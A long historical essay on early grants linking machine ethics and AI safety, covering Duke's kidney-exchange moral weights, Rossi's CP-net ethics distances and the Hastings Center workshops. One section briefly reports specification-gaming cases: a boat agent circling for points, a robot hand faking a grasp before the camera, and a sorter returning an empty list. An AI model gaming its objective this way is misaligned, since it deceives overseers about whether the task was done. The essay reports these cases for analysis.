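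Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about relabelling. It suspected that some proposals "nominally" addressed AI safety while the researchers continued with work they would have done anyway. It gave no number or examples, and such cases are hard to identify from outside. The papers in the institute's 2016 report include one on the Fourier analysis of hash functions, from a project led by Stefano Ermon at Stanford. The institute presented it as progress towards reasoning methods with formal guarantees. Such guarantees matter for safety, but a computer scientist with no interest in safety could have written the same paper. Rossi's project also adapted existing methods for handling constraints and preferences, though it applied them to ethical principles.

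### The 2018 round

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute said it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's money on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. In December 2017 it opened a second round with its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), this time only for research relevant to AGI. The institute explained that AI safety had grown considerably since 2015, but that many of the new groups and funders concentrated on short-term problems. Applicants had to deal with AGI directly or show that their project was "a necessary stepping stone" to making it safe.

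The expected share for computer science and related technical fields rose from about 50% to 70%. The rest was for law, ethics, economics, sociology, policy, education and outreach. The text of the call no longer mentioned machine ethics. Many of the topics suggested in the Future of Life Institute's *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) came from two safety agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and MIRI's *Agent Foundations*. The institute also warned applicants against "fishing for money" by recasting an existing research programme, a practice that had worried Open Philanthropy, and promised not to renew any such project that got funded anyway.

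According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million. Ten teams shared $2 million, so the success rate fell from about 12% to under 6%. Conn (2018) listed the winners in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* and quoted Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, who called the round "more narrowly focused on research in AGI safety and strategy".

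| Project leader | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | Governance of advanced AI | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | Mathematical theory of how to control a general AI | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Learning the preferences of different kinds of people | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Breaking difficult reasoning into small tasks | $225,000 |
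| The Anh Han, Teesside | Incentives to keep safety agreements in an AI race | $224,747 |
| José Hernández-Orallo, Cambridge | Types of AGI and their risks | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone, Texas | Teaching machines morality through feedback | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | How people cooperate in improvised teams | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Inverse reinforcement learning with several agents | $100,000 |
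| James Miller, Smith College | A guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

Of the new grantees, only Ermon and Evans had led projects in the first round, and both now had new subjects. The institute did not renew any of the 2015 machine ethics projects, Wallach's workshops, or the work on liability and codes of ethics. The timing would have suited a renewal, since the institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gave 31 August 2018 as the end date for the multi-year grants, and the new ones could start the next day. As with the first round, there is no public list of unsuccessful applicants, so the earlier grantees may not have applied again.

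The narrower focus still left room for machine ethics. Peter Stone's project at the University of Texas fits the definition as well as any of the three from 2015. The abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes teams of people and machines in which the people give a machine negative feedback whenever it does something they consider morally bad. Over time, this bottom-up approach would lead the machine to develop an "inner-conscience". Stone's $200,000 grant was 10% of the round, the same share that machine ethics had received in 2015, but it went to a new team.

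## What the funded moral-AI projects built

The most complete result of the three machine ethics grants of 2015 was a kidney-matching program that breaks ties according to the moral judgments of 289 people. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University built it and tested it on simulated patients. Francesca Rossi's team, led from Padova, found a way to measure how far a person's preferences depart from an ethical code. Daniel Weld's project ended up focusing more on explaining AI systems than on giving them norms. AI safety researchers used little of this work, and the Duke researchers later found reasons to doubt part of their method.

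### Two routes at Duke

Conitzer's team included the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. AI researchers can use one planning method for many problems because they have a general theory of what to aim for, the maximisation of expected utility. The team worried that, without a comparable theory of moral decisions, every new application might need its own ad hoc rules. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) proposed two routes to a general method, one through game theory and one through machine learning.

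Game theory studies situations in which people's choices affect one another. In the trust game, player 1 receives $100 and may hand some of it back to the experimenter, who triples it and passes it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any amount. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 gets $150, and if player 2 then returns $75, player 1 finishes with $125. The usual analysis starts from the last move: a player 2 who wants only money returns nothing, so player 1, expecting this, gives nothing. Real people usually give money in both roles, probably in part because many of them think it wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them.

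Conitzer and colleagues argued that adding altruism to the payoffs does not capture this, because what player 2 owes depends on what player 1 has already done. Conitzer had published a possible solution with two co-authors in 2008, which was to solve the game, change the players' preferences based on the result, and solve the game again. In January 2017, Conitzer and colleagues presented a "parking game" as an example. One driver can wait for a parking space or move aside for a second driver, who can then drive past or steal the space.

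| What happens | Driver 1 gets | Driver 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 waits | 3 | 0 |
| Driver 1 moves aside, driver 2 passes | 4 | 1 |
| Driver 1 moves aside, driver 2 steals the space | 0 | 3 |

In the ordinary analysis, driver 2 would steal the space if driver 1 moved aside, because stealing gives him 3 and passing gives him 1. Driver 1 therefore waits, so she gets 3 and he gets 0, although both would do better if she moved aside and he passed. The moral version changes driver 2's preferences so that he wants driver 1 to get at least the 3 she could have had by waiting, as long as he gets at least the 0 he would have had. Passing meets both conditions and stealing does not, so driver 1 can move aside, and she gets 4 and he gets 1.

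This method covers only games with two players who can see every earlier move. Game trees also leave out distinctions that many people care about. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill a different person. The tree represents both choices identically, as one death, but many people think that diverting the train is wrong and leaving it alone is not. Conitzer and colleagues suggested marking one action at each decision as the passive one. They expected to need other additions, such as one for what each person deserves. Each addition would put another moral distinction into the theory by hand, which makes the approach look more like ordinary top-down machine ethics than a general solution.

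In the machine-learning route, researchers describe a set of moral dilemmas by their morally relevant features, ask people which action is right in each, and train a program to predict the answers. In a narrow domain the features may be fairly obvious, such as the number of people a car is likely to kill and who was at fault. For a general system, Conitzer and colleagues hoped to take broader features from moral psychology, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. They also thought the routes could be combined by using the verdict of a moral game theory as one feature for the learning program, whose results could in turn reveal moral considerations missing from the theory.

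An early trial used an existing collection of short scenarios. In one, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk. People had rated each act from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). According to *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016), the team's best algorithm predicted the rating correctly 55% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a program that always gave the most common rating could beat 20% without learning anything about morality.

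Some critics objected that such a program could never be morally better than the people it learned from. Conitzer and colleagues replied that combining many people's judgments may cancel out individual mistakes, and they cited Guarini's work on revising what a network first learned. This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for prejudices that most people share. Conitzer acknowledged this in the Future of Life Institute's *The Evolution of AI* (2016), saying that the same tests a hundred years earlier would have produced much more racist and sexist answers, and that later generations may condemn how people now treat animals.

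### A kidney exchange with moral weights

Many people who need a kidney know someone willing to give them one, but their body would reject it. A kidney exchange lets such patient–donor pairs swap donors. Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too hard to do by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms. Many exchanges also prioritize some transplants, using weights that a committee chose. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020, first presented in 2018), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to get these weights from the public instead.

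To decide which facts about a patient should count, they first asked 100 people on the online platform Mechanical Turk to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty answers favoured considering age and 10 opposed it, though the instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its total. The figures were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health unrelated to kidney disease. The team kept these three attributes and left out having dependents, which came fourth with 18 and 5.

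They then reduced each attribute to two options. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people each chose which patient in all 28 pairs should get the only available kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices.

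To turn the choices into weights, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. It gives each patient *i* a score *p*, so that

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

The model estimates the scores that best fit all the choices at once. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the most popular patient's score to 1.

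| Age | Drinking | Other health | How often people chose this patient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
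| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second 81% of the time (1 / (1 + 0.236)). Participants penalised heavy drinking more than skin cancer, perhaps because they thought a patient could have avoided drinking heavily.

Freedman and colleagues also estimated the effect of each attribute separately. Their published table appears to list these results against the wrong patients. When reordered, the results imply that being 70 multiplies a patient's weight by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. Together they give 0.09 × 0.13 × 0.29 ≈ 0.003, which agrees with the bottom row.

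The matching program uses the weights only to break ties. Take a pool of three pairs. In pairs 1 and 3 the patient has blood type B and the donor type A, while in pair 2 it is the other way round. Patients 1 and 3 both need the kidney from donor 2, so only one of them can take part in a swap. Suppose the patients are as follows:

- Patient 1 is 30, drank heavily and is otherwise healthy (0.103).
- Patient 2 is 30, rarely drank and has had skin cancer (0.236).
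- Patient 3 is 70, rarely drank and is otherwise healthy (0.070).

The program first ignores the weights and finds that the most transplants it can arrange is two. It then looks only at solutions with two transplants and adds up the weights:

swap between pairs 1 and 2: 0.103 + 0.236 = 0.339

swap between pairs 2 and 3: 0.236 + 0.070 = 0.306

The program chooses the first swap, and the 70-year-old goes without. By the Bradley–Terry formula, about 60% of people would prefer patient 1 to patient 3, but the program decides against patient 3 every time the same tie comes up.

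The weights cannot reduce the number of transplants. If the program must choose between three patients from the bottom row of the table and two from the top row, it saves the three. Survey respondents had only compared one patient with one other, so Freedman and colleagues did not think the survey could justify saving fewer patients because of their personal characteristics.

They tested the program in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Incompatible pairs joined and left the pool, and each planned match had a 50% chance of falling through, as many real ones do. The program matched about 62% of pairs with or without the weights. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the weights, but adding them made patients in the top row nearly twice as likely to get one as those in the bottom row.

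Almost all of this difference occurred among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Type O patients can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and only type AB patients can take one from a type AB donor. Other pairs found matches at about the same high rate whatever their moral weight.

The exact size of the weights mattered surprisingly little. The team replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and got nearly the same matches. The two sets of weights can lead to different choices, such as when the options are to save the patients in the first and last rows of the table or those in the second and third. The original weights give the first and last a higher total (1.003 against 0.339), while the evenly spaced ones give the second and third a slightly higher total (1.997 against 1.993). Such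 conflicts seem to have been too rare in the simulations to affect the results. This is reassuring for the method, because the model's scores measure how often people prefer a patient, and nobody had shown that they also measure how much more important it is to save that patient.

Freedman and colleagues warned against using their weights in a real exchange. They noted that Mechanical Turk workers may not be representative, that real patients vary in age more than the study's two values allowed, and that doctors, donors and patients should have a say. They presented the study as a proof of concept for hybrid machine ethics. People listed the relevant features, which excluded attributes such as race that most of them rejected, and the program learned the weights from their choices. The team acknowledged that the remaining features can still carry hidden bias. The method also needs a problem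 that someone has already reduced to a few features, and kidney exchange is unusually easy to reduce this way.

### Preferences and ethics in the same format

In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016), Greene, Rossi and colleagues suspected that a machine might need something like general intelligence just to recognise which of its movements would break a rule like "don't kill". Brain research offered no easier route, since human moral judgment draws on many brain systems that also do other things. The team therefore started with the easier question of what format a machine could use for ethical principles if it had them.

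*Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) proposed representing ethical theories in formats AI researchers already had, because an ethical code ranks possible actions much as a person's preferences do. A duty-based theory could become a set of strict constraints. An action that meets them all is permissible, and if it is the only one that does, it is obligatory. For utilitarianism, the paper suggested adding up costs and finding the action with the lowest total. For theories that rank actions without using numbers, it suggested CP-nets.

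A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a set of statements about what someone prefers when everything else stays the same. Each feature of a decision is a point in a graph, and an arrow from one feature to another means that the preference about the second depends on the first. In *Moral Preferences*, a talk at MIRI, Rossi gave the example of a diner who prefers fish to meat and peaches to strawberries, and who wants white wine with fish but red wine with meat. An arrow therefore runs from the main course to the wine. These statements rank most of the eight possible meals, with fish, white wine and peaches at the top. The advantage over ranking every option directly grows quickly as features are added, because *n* yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ options.

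A program can compare a person's preferences with an ethical code if each is represented as a CP-net. The basic method counts the pairs of options that the two networks rank in opposite ways. A pair that only one network ranks counts as a partial disagreement. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, found this too slow for large networks, so they devised shortcuts. One turns each network into a complete ranking by taking the features in a fixed order, then calculates the share of pairs on which the rankings disagree.

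To illustrate what this measures, suppose an ethical code covers two features of a drive, road and speed. It recommends taking the motorway over a street past a school, keeping up with the traffic on the motorway, and driving slowly on the school street. Ann agrees about the road but wants to drive fast everywhere. Ben prefers the school street but agrees with the code about speed.

| Rank | Ethical code | Ann | Ben |
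|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motorway, fast | Motorway, fast | School street, slow |
| 2 | Motorway, slow | Motorway, slow | School street, fast |
| 3 | School street, slow | School street, fast | Motorway, fast |
| 4 | School street, fast | School street, slow | Motorway, slow |

Four options make six pairs. Ann disagrees with the code about one pair, so her distance is 1/6, or 0.17. Ben disagrees about four, so his is 4/6, or 0.67. If the program accepts any distance up to 0.5, it will accept Ann's preferences and reject Ben's, although Ann would speed past a school if she had to take that street. The distance counts disagreements but doesn't measure how serious they are. It also gives more weight to features early in the order, so a disagreement about the first one always produces a distance of at least 0.5.

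With nine features, the full comparison took about 33 seconds and the shortcuts took 27 milliseconds. The team also tested whether the shortcuts could identify which of two CP-nets was closer to a third. The one described above got this wrong about 9% of the time, and another, which needs no shared order of features, about 13%. The team lacked real data, so all the networks in these tests were random. The tests therefore support the shortcuts as a method of calculation, but they don't show whether a CP-net can represent anyone's ethics. In *CPMetric* (2018) a neural network learned to estimate the distances instead.

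The decision procedure uses two thresholds. If a person's preferences are close enough to the ethical code, the program follows them. Otherwise it goes down the person's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise with the code. Loreggia (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, reported that following the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own standards. The mathematics doesn't determine where the thresholds should be, so whoever sets them decides how far the program can depart from the person's preferences to follow the code.

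### Ethically bounded AI

In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) turned this into a general programme. They wanted AI systems to be free to find creative ways of reaching a goal, but only within ethical limits separate from that goal. CP-nets were their example of a top-down method. Their bottom-up example was a film recommender for children, which learns which films viewers like from their ratings and which films are acceptable from parents' examples. A setting controls the balance between the two, from following only the parents' examples to following only the ratings, which leaves the recommender with no ethical boundary.

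Their main evidence that AI needs such limits came from AI safety. They cited a list, collected by DeepMind researchers, of systems that followed their instructions literally but didn't do what their designers intended. A program in a boat-racing game went in circles hitting the same targets because this scored more than racing. A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. A sorting program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

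These examples only partly support the argument. A program that returns an empty list breaks no moral rule, so an ethical boundary would not stop it. Its designers had failed to specify what they wanted, and they could make the same mistake when writing the boundary. Rossi and Mattei's list of open problems included how to combine rules with learned behaviour, who should choose the ethical principles, and whether a system made of ethically bounded parts would be ethically bounded as a whole.

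Rossi and several colleagues went on using CP-nets to study human judgment. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) used them to model when people think breaking a rule is acceptable. In a summary of the later journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) reported that their preference-based model predicted people's views on cutting in line better than standard machine-learning methods did. CP-nets had now been tested on real moral data, although on a question where little is at stake.

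### Weld's project

Weld had been interested in harmless planning since at least 1994, when he and Oren Etzioni proposed that planning programs should be able to treat some conditions as things they must not disturb. The 2015 grant was meant to extend this idea to uncertain situations, but the best-known paper to credit the grant, Weld and Gagan Bansal's *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2019), is about explaining AI systems to their users. It argues, among other things, that people are more likely to notice when a system is pursuing the wrong objective if they can understand its reasoning. This is useful for safety, but it relies on people to spot harm, which Weld had proposed the machine should do itself.

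### What AI safety researchers took up

AI safety researchers showed some interest in the Padova work. Rossi spoke at the colloquium that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held in 2016, and asked in her talk whether narrow AI systems could be moral or whether this would have to wait for AGI. *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (Kumar, 2016) reports that she also took part in a workshop there on making AI systems transparent. Roman Yampolskiy, who in 2013 had dismissed attempts to build moral agents, included a chapter on CP-net distances in his 2018 collection on AI safety. But these were invitations to present the work, and there is little sign that safety researchers went on to use CP-nets themselves.

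The clearest case of reuse came from Rachel Freedman, the kidney study's first author, who did that work at Duke and then joined Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Her follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), used the Duke survey data to estimate how moral preferences vary across the population. Instead of using a single set of weights, it drew a different set from this range for each round of matching. A patient whom 40% of people would choose then has some chance of winning a tie, which removes the main unfairness in the example of the three pairs.

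The two fields also used similar mathematics without building on each other's work. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a system to perform simulated backflips by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. They converted the answers into a reward with the same kind of formula that the Duke team was using for kidney patients. This technique became a standard way to train language models. The Duke team did not cite the 2017 work, and the safety researchers did not need the kidney study because the Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952.

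The Duke team's aims may also have put safety researchers off. Conitzer told an interviewer in 2016 that an AI deciding to wipe out humanity was not a realistic threat and would not be for a long time. He said his team was working on the moral choices people face every day. The kidney study does mention a danger like the Golem Genie, but only as an objection to top-down ethics. Its matching program, which dealt with eight kinds of patient, was little help to researchers worried that a machine could take control of its own reward.

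### Second thoughts at Duke

The Duke group continued its work after its grant ended. In 2024 Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer published *Moral AI*, a book for general readers that covers safety, privacy, fairness and responsibility and returns to kidney allocation as a test of whether AI can include human morality. OpenAI also funded some of the group's research. TechCrunch reported in November 2024 that the money was part of a three-year, $1 million grant to Duke for work on "making moral AI" that aimed to predict human moral judgments in medicine, law and business.

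By then the group was testing an assumption behind its original survey, which had asked 289 participants to judge each pair of patients once and treated their answers as their moral preferences. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it. A larger study by Keswani and colleagues, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions and found changes of about 6% to 20%. Simple models of a person's choices also became less accurate over time.

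If people's answers change at random, the original result may hold. Random answers pull the weights closer together but usually don't change their order, which was what mattered in the simulations. The order is less reliable when two weights are close, as with the 30-year-old heavy drinker and the healthy 70-year-old. The problem for the method is worse if people are really changing their minds, because the designers then have to decide which of a person's views the program should follow, and they can't settle that by collecting more survey data.

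The group also interviewed twenty people about how they chose between patients. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) that participants gave the same attribute very different importance, used rules of thumb to simplify hard cases, and sometimes lacked confidence in their answers. The Bradley–Terry model reduces all of this to one number per patient. A 60% score could mean that most people mildly prefer one patient, that two groups strongly disagree, or that many participants were guessing, and a matching program that has only the weights cannot distinguish these cases.

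## The Hastings Center workshops, 2016–2018

Between April 2016 and spring 2018, Wendell Wallach's project "Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics" brought fifty people to three workshops run by the Hastings Center, the bioethics institute through which he had applied for his 2015 grant. People from machine ethics and AI safety organised the project together and discussed their methods at length. The organisers said it led to some useful introductions and a plan for an international congress on AI governance. But they named no joint research project between the two fields, and their report seems never to have got past the draft stage.

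### Organisers and participants

According to Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the transcript of a public panel at an ethics institute in New York, the project began with a conversation between Wallach and Stuart Russell. Bart Selman joined them as a co-chair, and the three then added a fourth, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, for his knowledge of how to govern new technologies. Wallach and colleagues say the proposal aimed to address questions that cross disciplines, develop joint strategies and research projects, and outline the first steps of a plan to make autonomous systems beneficial.

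The report's appendix lists fifty participants. Wallach and his co-author Colin Allen came from machine ethics, as did the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the philosophers John Sullins and Shannon Vallor, and Selmer Bringsjord, who uses formal logic to make robots follow moral rules. Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld, who led the three machine ethics projects of 2015, also took part.

The AI safety researchers included Russell and two others from Berkeley, Andrew Critch and the doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, also came, as did Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the 2015 research agenda and Open Philanthropy's review of the grants.

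Machine ethics was much better represented than in Puerto Rico, with six of the fifty participants, or nine counting the three grant holders. Wallach also found people from some of the other fields he had missed in Puerto Rico, such as David Woods, an engineer who studies how people and machines run complex systems together. Several participants were famous for other work, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

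Many founders of both fields did not attend, including James Moor, the Andersons and Marcello Guarini from machine ethics, and Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy from AI safety. No listed participant gave Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation. The organisers published only the names of those who came, so some of these people may have been invited and declined.

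Many of the participants also had limited opportunity to get to know each other at the workshops. Each of the three workshops had 20 to 25 people, for a total of at most 75 places, so at least half of the fifty people on the list must have come only once. The appendix doesn't list participants by workshop, and Soares and Bringsjord, for example, may never have attended the same one.

### What happened at the workshops

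The workshop series began in April 2016, though the report gives both that date and autumn 2015. *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach* (Kumar, 2016) dates the first workshop, which had 25 participants, to 24–26 April 2016 and the second to 30 October–1 November of the same year. The third took place in spring 2018.

**The first workshop** was mainly for experts to explain their fields to people who knew little about them. Wallach (2017) gave its purpose as "Exposure" in *Silo-Busting*, a set of conference slides. Some of the experts were interested in how to program moral sensitivity into a machine. Others were interested in how AI changes society, how engineers' biases and conflicts of interest affect their designs, or how governments should oversee the technology. Wallach told Kumar that he mostly wanted participants to see that "they weren't all reinventing the wheel".

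This took time and kept the discussion fairly general. Participants could share only the key ideas of each field, and the organisers found it hard to explain technical problems fully to people without technical training. The organisers also set aside unemployment, autonomous weapons and purely legal questions, on the grounds that other groups were already giving these more attention.

The second workshop was narrower, and the organisers invited mostly scientists, along with a few philosophers, ethicists and social theorists, to discuss value alignment and machine ethics. Some of the scientists had never worked on beneficial AI, and Wallach hoped they would start to research it seriously. Participants disagreed about whether machines could learn human values from behaviour or would also need to reason explicitly about ethics, and about how hard either would be.

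Wallach described how the two sides might work together using a hypothetical machine whose utility function needs 100,000 inputs. He guessed that AI researchers might think of 50,000 or 60,000 of them, and that people who had spent their careers on applied ethics would notice many of the rest. The numbers were only illustrative, but the example implies that computer scientists would design the system and ethicists would tell them what they had left out. Many machine ethicists, however, wanted a say in the design itself.

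**The third workshop** tried out a shared problem. Rossi recalled at the 2018 panel that the participants spent almost a full day on personal digital assistants, the successors to programs such as Apple's Siri. They took the technology one step at a time:

1. An assistant books a restaurant or buys a plane ticket when its owner asks.
2. It learns all its owner's preferences and acts on them without asking, so its designers need some way to keep it from doing anything illegal or immoral.
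3. It deals with other people's assistants, at first only to find a time when everyone can meet.
4. The assistants coordinate their owners' share purchases, which benefits all the owners but may amount to illegal market manipulation.

This case was a good choice for the two fields. By the last step, each assistant may be doing what its owner wants while harming other investors. Learning the owner's preferences perfectly would not prevent this, so the assistant would also need some regard for the law or for other people. The case also starts from products that already existed and leads gradually to more capable ones, which suited participants who doubted that AGI was worth discussing. But Wallach and colleagues give it only one paragraph in their report, and they propose neither a design nor a plan for developing one.

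The workshop also drafted guidelines on AI and children. The guidelines helped inspire Erica Kochi, a co-founder of UNICEF's innovation unit, to start an initiative on the subject with Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum, who had attended the first workshop.

### Insiders and outsiders

David Roscoe, who chaired the Hastings Center's advisory council, described himself as the only layperson in the room. In an essay for the report, he wrote of a "discernible tension" between insiders in AI development (technology executives, engineers and computer scientists) and outsiders (bioethicists, lawyers, economists, psychologists and people who spoke for the public). The two groups challenged each other respectfully, and all of them hoped that outsiders could influence how AI developed. Roscoe also noticed a "nagging concern" that the outsiders would fail and then have to trust the insiders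 to make the right decisions for everyone else.

The tension Roscoe saw was mainly about who had the power to decide what AI companies build, which is a different division from the one between AI safety and machine ethics. Arkin and Bringsjord build computer systems, so on his description they were insiders, as were Conitzer, Rossi and Weld. A philosopher and a safety researcher could agree completely about value alignment and still have very different amounts of influence over those decisions.

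At the panel in December 2018, an audience member asked whether AI experts had opened the door to outsiders or outsiders had thumped on it. Russell thought the experts had opened it because they realised their work was having global effects. He then compared Wallach to a little conscience standing on their shoulders, and Wallach added, "Banging on the door." Rossi's recollection was closer to Wallach's. She had told the audience that AI researchers at first expected somebody else to think about the consequences of their work, and that people from outside the field had first raised the problem of bias.

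### What the project promised and what appeared

The Future of Life Institute's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* reproduces the summary and technical abstract of Wallach's proposal, which differ slightly on the planned publications. The summary lists a special report and a dedicated issue of a scholarly journal, while the abstract lists a special report of the *Hastings Center Report* and a short version in a science or engineering journal.

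| Promised | What appeared |
|---|---|
| Three workshops | Three workshops, in April 2016, autumn 2016 and spring 2018 |
| Two public symposia, one of them webcast | Events in New York, with a webcast, and at Yale |
| A special report or journal issue | A 75-page draft on the web |
| A short version in a science or engineering journal | A paper by Wallach and Marchant, on governance only |
| Joint research projects | None named in the report |
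| An outline of a comprehensive plan | Three recommendations and a model of governance |

It is unclear whether the published report is a draft or the final version. The Hastings Center's news item *Policy Recommendations* calls it the final report in one place and links to the "draft final report" in another. The copy by Wallach and colleagues on Carnegie Council's website is also marked "draft" on its title page, though not in its file name. Only the executive summary was published separately without that label. The Hastings Center's project page, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*, lists the two public events, the recommendations and the summary, but no special report or journal issue, so the organisers probably never produced either.

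The draft consists largely of signed essays, none of which has authors from both machine ethics and AI safety. Vallor wrote the essay comparing the two approaches, and Russell wrote the one on his own approach. Selman wrote with Carla Gomes, a fellow computer scientist at Cornell, and Wallach wrote with Marchant. Vallor suggested ways the two fields could combine their methods but did not describe any project already doing so.

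The same is true of the later publications. Wallach and Marchant's paper, published by the professional engineering body IEEE, applies their existing ideas on governance to AI and robotics. Wallach and Vallor took part in the workshops, and their chapter *From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue* (2020) discusses both fields, but they are both ethicists.

### The claim to a seminal role

In the executive summary, Wallach and colleagues claim that the workshops "played a seminal role" in the growth of a worldwide network of people working on AI safety and ethics, which they call the project's major output. This is the organisers' own claim, and all four co-chairs contributed to the report. Elsewhere in it they are more cautious, admitting that the workshops' influence is "impossible to measure" and that historians of the field may not remember them.

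Participants' own reports are the best evidence for the claim. John Havens, who ran the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, wrote that he learned a great deal at the first workshop and met people who contributed to his work. Anja Kaspersen, a diplomat who attended all three workshops, said the people she met had been important for her thinking. Russell found the discussions "very helpful" for refining his idea of provably beneficial AI and relating it to older work on human welfare and morality.

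The workshops may also have helped Russell get funding. At the 2018 panel he said he had set up his Center for Human-Compatible AI partly because people at a workshop had connections to foundations. According to the report, Open Philanthropy made its major gift to the centre shortly after the first workshop. Dewey worked for Open Philanthropy, though it is unclear whether he attended that workshop. Russell already had money for this research from the Future of Life Institute and the US defence research agency DARPA, so he might well have found a donor anyway. If he got the funding because of the workshops, their largest material result was a centre for the value alignment side.

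Other evidence in the report weakens the case that the workshops were seminal. As examples of their influence, the organisers cite the later careers of participants such as Rossi, who helped found the AI, Ethics, and Society conference. But they had invited people who were already leaders or seemed likely to become leaders, and who would probably have done well without the three workshops. Havens, for example, was already directing the IEEE initiative when he arrived.

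The organisers also write that algorithmic bias and transparency received "little or no attention" at the first workshop, and that both became central to the field over the next two years. The network therefore grew largely around subjects that were not on the workshops' agenda. The $180,000 project probably had some value in helping a few dozen influential people understand each other's work better, but AI ethics would have expanded in much the same way without it.

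### The proposed congress

The report makes three recommendations. The first calls for universities to train more people in both AI and ethics, and for governments and foundations to fund research centres that work on putting human values into computer systems. Such a centre could have become a joint institution for the two fields. The second is a detailed study of AI in health care, covering research, treatment and public health. But Wallach put his own effort into the third, an International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI), which had much less to do with connecting machine ethics and AI safety.

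The congress grew out of an idea that Wallach and Marchant had been developing since 2013. They thought new technologies were changing too fast for legislators to keep up, and proposed a "governance coordinating committee" for each technology. The committee would follow the technology's development, keep track of everybody's rules and proposals, look for gaps, and bring the interested parties together to fill them, but it would not make laws. Wallach and Marchant compared it to the conductor of an orchestra.

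To fill a gap, the committee would look first for a technical solution, then for something companies could do themselves, and then for "soft law", such as industry standards and codes of conduct. It would turn to legislation only if these were not enough. Soft law can still have some force. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it. Value alignment and machine ethics both counted as technical solutions, so they were two of the many tools in this scheme.

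No country had set up such a committee by 2018. At the third workshop, Wallach proposed an international congress for 2020 or 2021 to get one started. The other participants thought this was too slow and unanimously asked for a congress within a year if possible. On 26 September 2018, during the UN General Assembly, seventy representatives of companies, UN bodies and other organisations met in New York and endorsed holding the congress in November 2019. They also wanted it to work towards an international body to oversee AI.

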